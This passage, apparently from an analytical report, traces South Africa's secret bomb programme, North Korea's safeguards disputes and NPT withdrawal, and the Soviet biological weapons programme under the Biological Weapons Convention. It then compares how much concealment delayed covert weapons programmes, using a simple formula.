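South Africa began researching uranium enrichment in secret in the 1960s, at first in a small warehouse in Pretoria. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, so many people knew about the work by the end of the decade that the government decided to reveal it and hide only its purpose. In July 1970 Prime Minister John Vorster told Parliament about plans for a pilot plant, stressed its peaceful uses and offered to accept safeguards on certain conditions.

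The IAEA inspected South Africa's American-supplied research reactor and later its French-built power station at Koeberg, but not its pilot enrichment plant, known as the Y-Plant. South Africa could build the Y-Plant openly, beside its nuclear research centre at Pelindaba, whereas Iraq had to pass off its main enrichment plant as a transformer factory.

South Africa hid the bomb work much more carefully. In 1971 the mining minister approved research on nuclear explosives for civilian uses such as mining, and in 1974 Prime Minister Vorster approved the development of a device and a test site. Officials disagree about when the aim became military. F. W. de Klerk, the president who later disclosed the programme, said 1974, but Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, says 1977.

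### The Kalahari test site

By 1977 the scientists had two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert, 385 and 216 metres deep, and a gun-type device to put in one of them. Like the Hiroshima bomb, it was designed to fire one piece of uranium into another. The Y-Plant had not yet made any highly enriched uranium, so the scientists planned a rehearsal with a harmless core in August and a real test the following year.

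A Soviet satellite found the site on 30 July (Barletta and Ellington, 1999, *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*). A second satellite passed over it a week later, and the Soviet government told the United States, which soon confirmed the discovery. On 22 August France, which had the contract for Koeberg, warned South Africa of "grave consequences" for their relations. South Africa abandoned the site that month.

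The discovery did not stop the programme. It gave nobody the right to inspect the Y-Plant or the bomb workshops, and a gun-type bomb doesn't strictly need a test. The one dropped on Hiroshima was of a design that had never been tested. But the discovery may have done lasting damage to the programme's organisation. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who helped the IAEA examine the programme in 1993, writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that the scientists' poor security embarrassed the government so much that it gave the weapons work to Armscor, the state arms company. Armscor's engineers were better at security, but they did not understand physics, and the new arrangement excluded the physicists who had designed the bomb.

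Satellite evidence was not always so clear. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash, typical of a nuclear explosion, over the South Atlantic. A panel of scientists appointed by President Carter thought it was probably something else, but the CIA and other government bodies disagreed. Stumpf denies that South Africa was responsible, and points out that it did not put highly enriched uranium into a device until that November.

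### Six bombs in ten years

In May 1981 Armscor opened a bomb factory called Circle, deep inside a vehicle-testing ground near Pretoria. The sign at the turn-off read "Workshop", and an earth bank hid the building from a nearby road. Managers refused to put sophisticated communications equipment on the roof in case foreign analysts noticed it. Uranium scrap went back to Pelindaba at night.

About 100 people worked on South Africa's programme in the early 1980s, only 20 of whom built the bombs, and the staff had grown to 300 by 1989. Barletta and Ellington put the peak at about 400 and the total over the programme's life at about 1,000. Iraq's nuclear programme employed several thousand people, though the South African counts may leave out many of those who ran the enrichment plant.

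Stumpf puts the total cost at less than 680 million rand, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The dollar figure is probably too low, because the rand was worth far more in the early 1980s. Circle's annual budgets and a later extension account for perhaps 200 million rand. Most of the rest presumably went on enriched uranium.

The Y-Plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1978, about seven years after construction began. It had made enough for one bomb by late 1979, but a runaway chemical reaction had shut it down that August, and it delivered no more until July 1981. In *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes*, Laderman, Gough and colleagues (2026) compare North Korea (the DPRK) with nine other nuclear states. They estimate that the plant's total output was about 990 kg of highly enriched uranium, including 478 kg enriched to about 87%,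 enough for eight bombs of South Africa's design.

Accounts of how quickly South Africa built its bombs conflict. Stumpf describes an orderly pace of just under one a year, matched to the uranium supply. Kelley says that a dummy military test in about 1982 exposed a serious safety defect, and that Armscor then completed no devices until 1988. The Institute for Science and International Security dates the first fully approved bomb to August 1987, which fits Kelley's account better than Stumpf's. By the end of the programme, South Africa had six complete devices, five of which an aircraft could deliver, and an unfinished seventh.

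Armscor officials blamed secrecy for some of the delay, because it forced Circle to make many parts itself. Sanctions had a similar effect. The programme smuggled in valves, furnaces and machine tools, but it could not buy a suitable seal for the enrichment plant's compressors, so its engineers had to develop one.

But South Africa was in no great hurry. It planned to neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb, to tell the United States privately in a crisis, and to hold a test only if that brought no help. This needed only a few bombs, and in 1985 the government limited the programme to seven. Kelley takes the years spent fixing the defect as a sign that the bombs were not vital to South Africa's war in Angola. The slow pace is therefore only weak evidence of a large concealment penalty.

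The comparison with Iraq is more informative. South Africa could admit to having an enrichment plant and made hundreds of kilograms of bomb material, while Iraq had to hide its enrichment work and made almost none, despite spending far more. South Africa's own uranium mines, scientists trained in Europe and the United States, and better management partly explain the difference, but being able to build the plant in public must also have helped.

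### Joining the treaty with a secret past

In September 1989, the month he became president, de Klerk told his advisers that South Africa would have to give up both apartheid and the bomb to end its isolation. Technicians began taking the bombs apart in secret in July 1990. Armscor posted soldiers along the road when it moved the uranium at night, but withdrew them after local people began asking what was going on. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. The last of the bomb uranium returned to Pelindaba on the night of 5–6 September, ten days before the country's safeguards agreement took effect.

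The government kept its past programme secret for another eighteen months. This broke no rule, since the treaty does not cover what a state did before joining. But South Africa had to declare its remaining uranium, and inspectors who saw a large stock of weapons-grade metal soon suspected where it came from. Western intelligence agencies also told the inspectors about a building where scientists had tested a bomb's uranium core. On 24 March 1993, after press leaks and pressure from the African National Congress, de Klerk told Parliament about the six bombs.

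IAEA inspectors needed 21 months to check the uranium accounts, even though South Africa cooperated. The Y-Plant's waste filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the bombs had, so a small error in measuring the waste could have concealed missing bomb material. The IAEA accepted the accounts as complete in September 1993.

### How inspectors caught North Korea

North Korea began building a small reactor at Yongbyon in 1979 and joined the NPT in December 1985, shortly before the reactor started running. The treaty gives new members eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years. In that time it built most of a large plant for extracting plutonium, which it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

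In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea reported extracting only about 100 grams of plutonium. Inspectors took samples of this plutonium and the waste that had supposedly come from the same work. The two did not match, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared. Albright says it may have been enough for one or two bombs.

Inspectors found the discrepancy in North Korea within months, though they had missed a much larger programme in Iraq for years. They were more suspicious after Iraq, and North Korea had declared the plant, so they could take samples there. They had less success finding out what had happened to the plutonium. North Korea would not let them into two sites that seemed to hold more waste. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, which its agreement allowed but which it rarely requested. North Korea refused, and in March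 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

North Korea suspended its decision to leave the treaty in June 1993. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how much plutonium the reactor might have made earlier, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

### The freeze and the breakout

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down the reactor and the plutonium plant and stopped building two much larger reactors. In return, the United States agreed to arrange new power reactors less suited to making bomb material, and deliveries of heavy fuel oil. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon to monitor the freeze, but North Korea still would not let them investigate the missing plutonium. The spent fuel unloaded in 1994 stayed in the country.

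In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a second programme, to enrich uranium for weapons. The oil deliveries then stopped. On 22 December North Korea began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras, and five days later it ordered the inspectors out. It declared that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect on 11 January 2003, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the three months' notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006.

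| Period | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1992 | No inspectors at the new plants | One small reactor, most of a plutonium plant and perhaps enough plutonium for one or two bombs |
| October 1994 to December 2002 | Freeze at Yongbyon, with inspectors present | No new plutonium there, but suspected secret work on enrichment |
| January 2003 to October 2006 | Withdrawal from the treaty | First test after 45 months |
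| July 2007 to April 2009 | Second shutdown, which North Korea had begun to reverse by September 2008 | Five facilities closed |
| April 2009 to 2026 | No inspectors | Five more tests by 2017, at least three enrichment sites and about 75 warheads |

The quick progress after 2003 owed a lot to earlier work. North Korea already had a reactor, a plutonium plant and the spent fuel from 1994, which by outside estimates contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. The freeze had stopped plutonium production for eight years, and the two larger reactors were still unfinished in 2007, but it had left in place what North Korea needed to restart quickly. The 45 months therefore don't fairly measure how fast a state can build a bomb from scratch once it stops hiding.

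### What North Korea gained by leaving

Breakout allowed North Korea to run its known plants without disguising their purpose, though it revealed its enrichment programme only in November 2010. It was much more open by 2026. Kim Jong Un visited a new enrichment building at Yongbyon in June, and state media published photographs of centrifuges on both floors. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026) reports that the agency identified the building by comparing those photographs with satellite images. The building could hold up to 28 centrifuge cascades. In the autumn, North Korea built the exterior of an extension to an older enrichment plant in about six weeks, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

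North Korea's secrecy is now closer to wartime state secrecy. The programme's main purpose is no longer in doubt, but the state still hides details that would help an enemy, such as how many weapons it has. Laderman and colleagues estimate 75 warheads, while the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, spoke in April of "a few dozen" (Euronews, 2026).

Even after leaving the treaty, North Korea had no economy like the one Groves could draw on. The United States had the world's largest industrial economy in the 1940s, and the Soviet Union could take uranium from half of Europe. North Korea was small and poor, and after its first test the UN Security Council banned it from importing nuclear-related goods, so it still had to hide its purchases long after it had stopped hiding its reactor. In its *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011), the UN Panel of Experts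 judged that sanctions had clearly not stopped the nuclear programme, but it also described several seizures of banned shipments.

North Korea is still short of bomb material. Laderman and colleagues say that each new kind of weapon it wants competes for the same limited supply, although its new enrichment plants may soon ease the shortage. The United States had more than 200 nuclear weapons by the early 1950s, within about seven years of its first test. North Korea has about 75, twenty years after its own. China was also poor when it tested its first bomb in 1964, but it built up large stocks of material early. It tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb two years later, while North Korea took ten or eleven years. China had far more people and land than North Korea, so sanctions cannot explain the whole difference.

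### When a government stops hiding

A programme can thus move from one kind of secrecy to the other while keeping the same reactors and staff. The timing depends partly on how much punishment the government expects and how much it can bear.

In 1977 South Africa wanted French reactors and Western support against the Soviet Union, and it gave up its test site within weeks of the site being discovered. Stumpf argues that sanctions later went too far, and that the United States lost its influence when it cut off reactor fuel. This may explain why South Africa continued the programme, but not why it began, because Vorster approved the explosives work in 1974, before the United States stopped supplying fuel in 1975 or 1976.

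By the end of 2002, North Korea had less to lose. The oil shipments had stopped, and the promised power reactors were years late. It could not receive their main components until it had satisfied the IAEA about its past nuclear activities, and the agency expected those checks to take three or four years. Staying in the agreement therefore meant explaining the missing plutonium. North Korea could also shell Seoul with artillery, so an attack on Yongbyon would have been much riskier than Israel's attack on Osirak.

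The first penalties for leaving were also mild. The Security Council only expressed "concern" in April 2003, and it did not impose sanctions until after the nuclear test in 2006. By then North Korea had the bomb, and it has treated later warnings as tolerable. In September 2026 the IAEA's members passed a resolution expressing "growing concern" about North Korea's nuclear work, and Kim Yo-jong, the leader's sister, called people who hoped for the country's disarmament "idiots". North Korea began building the latest extension at Yongbyon the same month.

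## The Soviet biological weapons programme: a ban with no inspectors

The Soviet Union enlarged its biological weapons programme in the 1970s, just after it had helped to write a treaty banning such weapons. There were no inspectors in the country, whereas North Korea had inspectors and expelled them before it resumed making plutonium. The Soviet case is therefore a fairly good test of whether a legal ban alone forces a programme to stay small.

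### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final wording. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975.

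Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but no agency checks that they keep the promise. A member that suspects another can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, as UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* explains. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, so neither procedure could force it to open a laboratory to inspectors.

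The convention did little to restrict supplies either. It gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and materials for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries did not begin to coordinate export controls on biological equipment until the early 1990s.

### Expansion behind a civilian front

The Soviet programme had existed since 1928. Leitenberg dates the decision to expand it massively to the end of 1971, a few months before the government signed the convention. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) describes the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov as the most influential advocate. Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a memorandum modelled on an earlier proposal for the Soviet atomic bomb, asking for a secret, long-term effort with large state resources. This account comes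 from a scientist who had only heard about the memorandum from friends. Several former weapons scientists thought that Ovchinnikov had little interest in the weapons themselves and wanted influence and money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West.

A top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the military work and the creation of Biopreparat, which was supposedly a civilian body in the pharmaceutical sector but reported to a directorate of the Defence Ministry. Another edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The Soviet Union already had a large industry making medicines and food supplements by similar methods, so new biological institutes did not look out of place. This was a much better disguise than Iraq's "transformer factory" at Tarmiya.

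The main scholarly history of the programme is a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. It puts the number of scientists, engineers and support staff at 65,000, according to Theriot's review, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, divided among Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight were plants that the government could switch to weapons production if a major war seemed likely.

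A staff of 65,000 is about half the Manhattan Project's peak and many times the several thousand people in Iraq's nuclear programme. The comparison is rough, because the Soviet figure may include people who worked in the programme at different times, or on defensive research that the convention allows. Carus (2014) also warns in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, another review of the book, that the book leaves large gaps, such as the intelligence services' laboratories, mostly because Russia still keeps so much secret.

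### Who knew

Zilinskas writes that the programme was classified even more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Biopreparat's own managers lacked the clearance to learn of decisions made at the top. The KGB told staff that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some staff found these briefings crude, but they had no way to check the claims.

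The United States could not easily prove its innocence either. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation to a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, and complained that the visit was superficial. For more than a year after Nixon's decision, American agencies had also used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that a secret American programme was continuing. The White House found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg, who later interviewed Soviet officials, concludes that this deception did not influence the Soviet decision to violate the convention.

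Soviet officials also deceived one another. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal papers from the programme's last years. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent fifteen people a draft that proposed exchanging some information with the United States. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the government had said, and the Foreign Ministry gave way the next day. That May, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a letter giving a very selective account of the programme. Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal while he was denying its existence to Western leaders. Hoffman is more cautious about what Gorbachev knew before that letter.

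### Why laboratories are harder to identify than enrichment plants

An enrichment plant has few possible uses, and inspectors can check it by taking samples and accounting for its uranium. Microbes multiply, so an inventory of them proves much less, and vaccine makers have good reasons to keep dangerous ones. The convention therefore bans biological agents only in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. An inspector would have to judge what a laboratory is for, and the same problem might arise with a data centre.

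British and American experts had this difficulty in January 1991, when they visited four Biopreparat institutes that a defector had already described in detail. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, describes the visits in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). Long negotiations over the terms had given the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials closed parts of the main research building and claimed that quarantine rules required it. At an institute in Leningrad, they said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that a suspicious grinding machine was for salt.

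The buildings were harder to explain. On later visits, the experts found production halls built to withstand attack, stricter containment than the current work needed, and space for weapon-filling lines. These features convinced people who already knew the programme's history, but they might not have been enough to identify one unfamiliar factory among hundreds.

Inspecting such an industry can also expose many commercial secrets. When Russian experts made return visits to two Pfizer sites in the United States in February 1994, the company would not let them in until Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly says the affair alarmed the whole American pharmaceutical industry. Members of the convention spent several years negotiating a protocol that would have added verification, but the United States came to oppose it. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) recounts how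 the American delegation demanded an end to the negotiating group's mandate in December 2001. The convention now has 189 members and still has no inspectors.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals closed to foreigners, and killed at least 68 people. The first public report in the West appeared six months later in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from that spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19.

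In March 1980 an American intelligence committee judged it highly probable that the site still had an active weapons programme (State Department, *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*). The State Department dissented in part. It accepted that the accident had involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was producing any at the time.

The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in the region and some animals reportedly died before people did. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to look at the evidence. He was sceptical of the agencies' case, which relied mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The agencies' credibility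 suffered further when investigators could not substantiate another American accusation, that Soviet allies had used a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. In 1988, after Soviet scientists presented autopsy data in the United States, Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible".

Meselson's team did not get into the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The researchers examined tissue from the victims and, on a second visit, worked out where most of them had been. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Meselson now agreed that the anthrax had come from Compound 19.

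Establishing this much had taken fifteen years, and people still disagreed about what the site had been doing. Meselson estimated that less than a gram had escaped, which left open the possibility of permitted defensive research. American weapons experts thought pounds must have escaped. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said the site had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

The best early clue to the programme was an accident, which people involved in the programme later said happened because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. The government continued the work by setting up a new site at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, to make up for the lost production.

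### Vladimir Pasechnik and the admission of 1992

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of the Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in late October 1989. British and American intelligence had known roughly what to look for and had collected a lot of material by the mid-1980s, but David Kelly says it took a defector to convince senior policymakers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed that the programme was ten times larger than either country's intelligence services had estimated.

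Even then, Western governments moved slowly. President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev in Malta a few weeks after the defection and did not mention the subject. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. Between that month and July 1991, by Leitenberg's count, Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the programme, without success. Western governments also wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and arms control, and were probably reluctant to weaken a leader who was already in trouble at home.

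Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were correct, and in May he said so publicly. In September Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its biological sites. Western experts visited four non-military sites in 1993 and 1994, but Russia never let them into its military laboratories, and the talks ended in 1996. Zilinskas writes that the government withdrew Yeltsin's admission after Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, and has since maintained that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

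### How much the ban restrained the programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Legally, this was concealment from an international ban, but the ban was little more than a promise, and the government kept much of the freedom of wartime state secrecy. It could pay for dozens of institutes from the state budget and recruit from the country's universities, as it had for the atomic bomb. Foreign governments looked for the programme but had no right to enter the buildings. Discovery led to years of diplomatic complaints but few real penalties. In April 2002 the United States refused to certify that Russia was complying with the convention, but this mainly delayed American funding for reducing the threat from Russia's weapons.

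The programme still had to maintain cover stories and extra layers of secrecy, and the government could not use the weapons to deter an enemy that was not supposed to know about them. Nobody seems to have estimated how much these precautions slowed the work. A smaller or more open country might have found it much harder to violate the ban. The Soviet state owned the whole pharmaceutical industry and could close a city to foreigners, which few governments can do.

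The prospect of outside scrutiny may have changed the programme before any foreign expert arrived. In November 1986 the Politburo began discussing a proposal to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else. This would have removed the evidence hardest to explain to a visitor, while leaving the laboratories and factories that could replace the stockpiles. Leitenberg says the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989, around the time Pasechnik defected.

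## The programmes compared: how much delay comes from hiding

The United States and the Soviet Union each had a bomb within about four years of deciding to build one. Iraq had none after nine years, and Iran has no known bomb after four decades. The table compares these programmes with the others. For the bomb projects, the years run from the decision to seek a bomb to the first device or the end of the attempt. Most of the dates come from *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* by the political scientist Jacques Hymans.

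| Programme | Treaty status | Inspectors | Supply controls | Peak scale | Years | How outsiders found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | No treaty | None | None | About 125,000 people | 3 | Soviet spies, during the war |
| First Soviet bomb | No treaty | None | Western hold on uranium and some equipment | Roughly 130,000 people, perhaps more | 4 | Informants, then fallout from the first test |
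| South Africa | Outside the NPT until 1991 | At reactors, not at the enrichment plant | Sanctions and refused nuclear supplies | 300–400 people on the bombs | 5 | A Soviet satellite, in 1977 |
| North Korea | In the NPT from 1985 to 2003 | From 1992 to 2002, with limits | Export controls, later UN sanctions | Staff unknown, about 75 warheads by 2026 | 26 | American satellites in the 1980s, IAEA samples in 1992 |
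| Iraq | In the NPT | At declared sites | Export controls | Several thousand people | 9, no bomb | Mostly inspectors, after the 1991 war |
| Iran | In the NPT | At declared sites | Export controls and sanctions | Staff unknown, thousands of centrifuges after exposure | 41 so far, no known bomb | Exiles in 2002, Western intelligence in 2009 |
| Soviet biological weapons | In the convention | None | Few | Up to 65,000 people | Not comparable, since the programme predated the ban | An outbreak in 1979, a defector in 1989 |

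The two bomb projects with no treaty to break were the fastest. Of the three countries in the table that sought a bomb while they were members of the NPT, only North Korea got one, and it announced its withdrawal first. But some of the entries are debatable. South Africa's entry is five years because it built its first device in 1979, but its first fully approved bomb came in 1987, after 13 years. Hymans regards North Korea's 2006 test as a failure and counts to 2009, which makes 29 years instead of 26.

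The staff numbers also measure different things. South Africa's numbers include only people who did the secret weapons work. The US National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) notes that thousands more probably worked in uranium mining, conversion and enrichment, which were not secret.

### Where the time goes

Concealment hindered the programmes in at least five ways: it limited their size, made purchasing slower and more expensive, forced them to use second-choice technology, divided their teams, and led to stoppages after exposure or attack. These problems did not affect every programme equally.

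A hidden plant has to stay small enough to pass for something else. Fordow had room for only about 6% of the centrifuges that Iran planned for Natanz. A state can try to make up the difference with several small plants, but each needs its own cover story, guards and trained staff. Iraq started a second enrichment plant but could not equip it.

Buying is slower when the seller must not learn what the goods are for. Groves could put his orders ahead of almost everyone else's, while suppliers fulfilled only seven of about thirty contracts with Iraq's front company. *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons* (Grape, Branger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten nuclear programmes and concluded that export controls made Iraq's purchases difficult but did not block its chosen method, because simple, old equipment was good enough. Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, had so much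 trouble with the controls that it turned to smuggling.

The need to hide can also push a state towards a worse technology. Iraq chose calutrons partly because export officials were not watching for the parts. But calutrons release far more uranium into their surroundings than centrifuges do, which makes them harder to hide. The National Research Council thinks a state would be very unlikely to use calutrons in secret today unless it could not get centrifuges.

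This effect seems to have been less common than one might expect. Grape and colleagues found that secrecy had little influence on whether states chose uranium or plutonium, and that foreign suppliers mattered much more. Nobody copied South Africa's enrichment process because it was so inefficient, but South Africa had developed it to earn more from its uranium exports.

Secrecy rules also kept colleagues apart in the Manhattan Project, but Groves could see all the parts and had rival methods to compare. Iraq had two competing groups under different patrons. In a discussion of Hymans's book (McAllister, Chase and colleagues 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*), the political scientist Gaurav Kampani adds that Jaffar restricted contact among his own specialists. He also points out that a clandestine programme operates outside the institutions that normally check experts' claims, so political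 leaders find it harder to tell good work from bad. If Hamza's story is true, the few grams of enriched uranium that Jaffar's group made to quiet its critics are an example.

Stoppages are the most visible part of the penalty, but they depend on how other governments react. Exposure halted Iran's enrichment for a little over two years and North Korea's plutonium production for eight. South Africa lost a test site but kept building bombs. Pakistan faced even milder consequences. According to the National Research Council, American intelligence identified its secret enrichment plant at Kahuta early on, and the United States cut off aid in 1977 and again in 1979. But Switzer recounts that Washington then tolerated the programme because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

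### A simple model

A rough formula puts these parts together:

time = work ÷ (resources × efficiency) + stoppages

"Work" is everything the programme must do to get a first device, "resources" is how much effort it can put in each year, and "efficiency" is the share of that effort that is not wasted. The numbers in the next table are invented and describe a job of 100 units of work.

| Invented programme | Calculation | Years |
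|---|---|---|
| Open, 40 units a year, full efficiency | 100 ÷ (40 × 1) | 2.5 |
| Only 10 units a year | 100 ÷ (10 × 1) | 10 |
| 10 units a year, 70% efficiency | 100 ÷ (10 × 0.7) | 14.3 |
| The same, with 3 years of stoppages | 100 ÷ (10 × 0.7) + 3 | 17.3 |

The limit on the programme's size causes half of the extra time here. Inefficiency also delays a small programme more. A fall in efficiency to 70% adds more than four years at 10 units a year, but would add only about one year at 40. If a worse technology raised the work required from 100 units to 150, the hidden programme would need over 24 years.

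The total is about seven times that of the open programme, but hiding explains only part of the difference, because a small, poor country could never have put in 40 units a year. If it could have managed 12 in the open, it would have needed 8.3 years, and hiding would account for about 9 of the 17 years instead of nearly 15. Comparing such a state with the Manhattan Project therefore overstates the concealment penalty. A real estimate requires guessing how long the same state would have taken without hiding.

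The formula also assumes that extra resources always help, but some steps have to wait for others. Plutonium has to build up in a reactor before anyone can extract it, whatever the budget.

### Why later projects took longer

Hymans counts 17 states that made a dedicated attempt to get the bomb, leaving out those that only explored the idea. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, taking about 17 years on average, and Iran's outcome was uncertain. The 17-year average is close to the total in the invented example only by coincidence.

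Hymans admits that all lists of this kind are unreliable. The later average rests on just Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea, which by his dates took 18, 5 and 29 years. But the slowdown remains if the disputed dates are changed. With 13 years for South Africa and 26 for North Korea, the average rises to 19.

This pattern is surprising because the technology was getting older and better known. Experience with reactors does not explain it either, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had almost none when they began, while most of the later states had run a research reactor for years.

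Hymans blames bad management. He thinks a bomb project works well when political leaders give scientists ample resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment. Rulers of states with weak institutions tend to interfere instead, and many of the later attempts were in such states.

The reviewers in the discussion by McAllister and colleagues accepted that projects had slowed, but two of them doubted Hymans's explanation. Matthew Fuhrmann noted that the Soviet Union had the kind of personal, arbitrary rule that Hymans considers harmful, yet ran the second most efficient project in history. He also thought Hymans had dismissed other causes too quickly, such as the urgency of a world war. Kampani objected that Saddam Hussein had largely left his nuclear scientists alone until 1987 and they had still achieved little, while the same government had managed to build missiles and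 chemical weapons. Kampani put more weight on Iraq's weak industry and shortage of skilled people.

Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies, which unusual people or circumstances can overcome. In China, for example, General Nie Rongzhen protected the bomb scientists from much of the political interference around them. The reply is reasonable, but a theory that allows for exceptional managers is hard to disprove. Beria threatened to send plant managers to prison, which does not seem to show respect for professional independence, yet his project took only four years.

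Hymans's dividing line, 1970, is also the year the NPT came into force, which suggests another explanation. Of the ten later projects, six were in countries that joined the treaty and stayed in it: Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Iraq, Iran and Syria. None of the six is known to have a bomb. Pakistan and South Africa succeeded outside the treaty, and Brazil, also outside it, gave up. North Korea joined but tested its first bomb only after announcing its withdrawal. Ten cases are not many, and the countries that stayed in the treaty may have wanted the bomb less or had more to lose. Still, the split suggests that having to hide from inspectors matters at least as much as management. The two causes overlap if secrecy makes bad management harder to notice.

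The need for fissile material is another reason why old knowledge did not make later projects faster. Laderman and colleagues compare nuclear states and find that latecomers gain a lot in designing and testing weapons. North Korea progressed from early devices to a claimed hydrogen bomb in six tests, while the United States and the Soviet Union needed long series of experiments. But the supply of fissile material largely determined how big each programme became and how fast it grew. Most of the other states solved that problem by building up a stock early or getting help from abroad.

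Published knowledge thus helps most with the part of the job that is easiest to hide. A latecomer still has to build and run the plants that make the bomb material, and inspectors and export officials concentrate on those plants. The 2026 comparison covers only countries that got the bomb, so it cannot show directly whether a lack of material stopped the others.

### The record of states that hid

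Narang's scheme has two groups besides the sprinters and the hiders. Narang's earlier article, *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2017), argued that a state's choice of strategy affects its chance of success. *A look at how countries go nuclear, and why some do not* (Dizikes, 2022) lists the states in most of the groups.

| Strategy | Meaning | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | Building the bomb as fast as possible, with little fear of interference | 6 of 6 succeeded: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India |
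| Sheltered pursuit | Building it while a major power protects or tolerates the programme | 3 of 3 succeeded: Israel, Pakistan and North Korea |
| Hiding | Building it in secret, without such protection | 1 of 10 succeeded: South Africa |
| Hedging | Developing the ability but stopping short of a bomb | Not a direct attempt: Japan, Germany, Sweden and others |

South Africa was an unusual hider because it was outside the NPT and had publicly announced its enrichment plant. Narang gives another reason for its success: the great powers could not see well into the Southern Hemisphere. None of the ten hiders got a bomb while concealing its enrichment work from treaty inspectors, so the record for states in Iraq's position is even worse than one success in ten.

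The protected states had secrets too. American scientists visited Israel's Dimona reactor roughly once a year from 1961 to 1969, and according to the National Research Council the Israelis kept them out of most key areas. North Korea misled the IAEA about its plutonium. But unlike Iraq and Syria, these states each had a powerful country that tolerated the programme or shielded it from the consequences.

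Narang's table counts successes, which is a different measure from speed. By his account, Syria's reactor was within weeks of completion when Israeli jets destroyed it, so hiding had not prevented Syria from building it. In terms of the formula, Syria met a permanent stoppage when its work was nearly finished. Some of the other hiders also gave up under pressure or lost a war. These failures are good evidence that getting caught harms a programme, but weaker evidence that working in secret is slow.

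### The case for small centrifuge plants

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, thinks the barriers to a secret bomb are much lower than this record implies. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that nearly all states could make a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports, and that such a programme would be extremely hard to detect.

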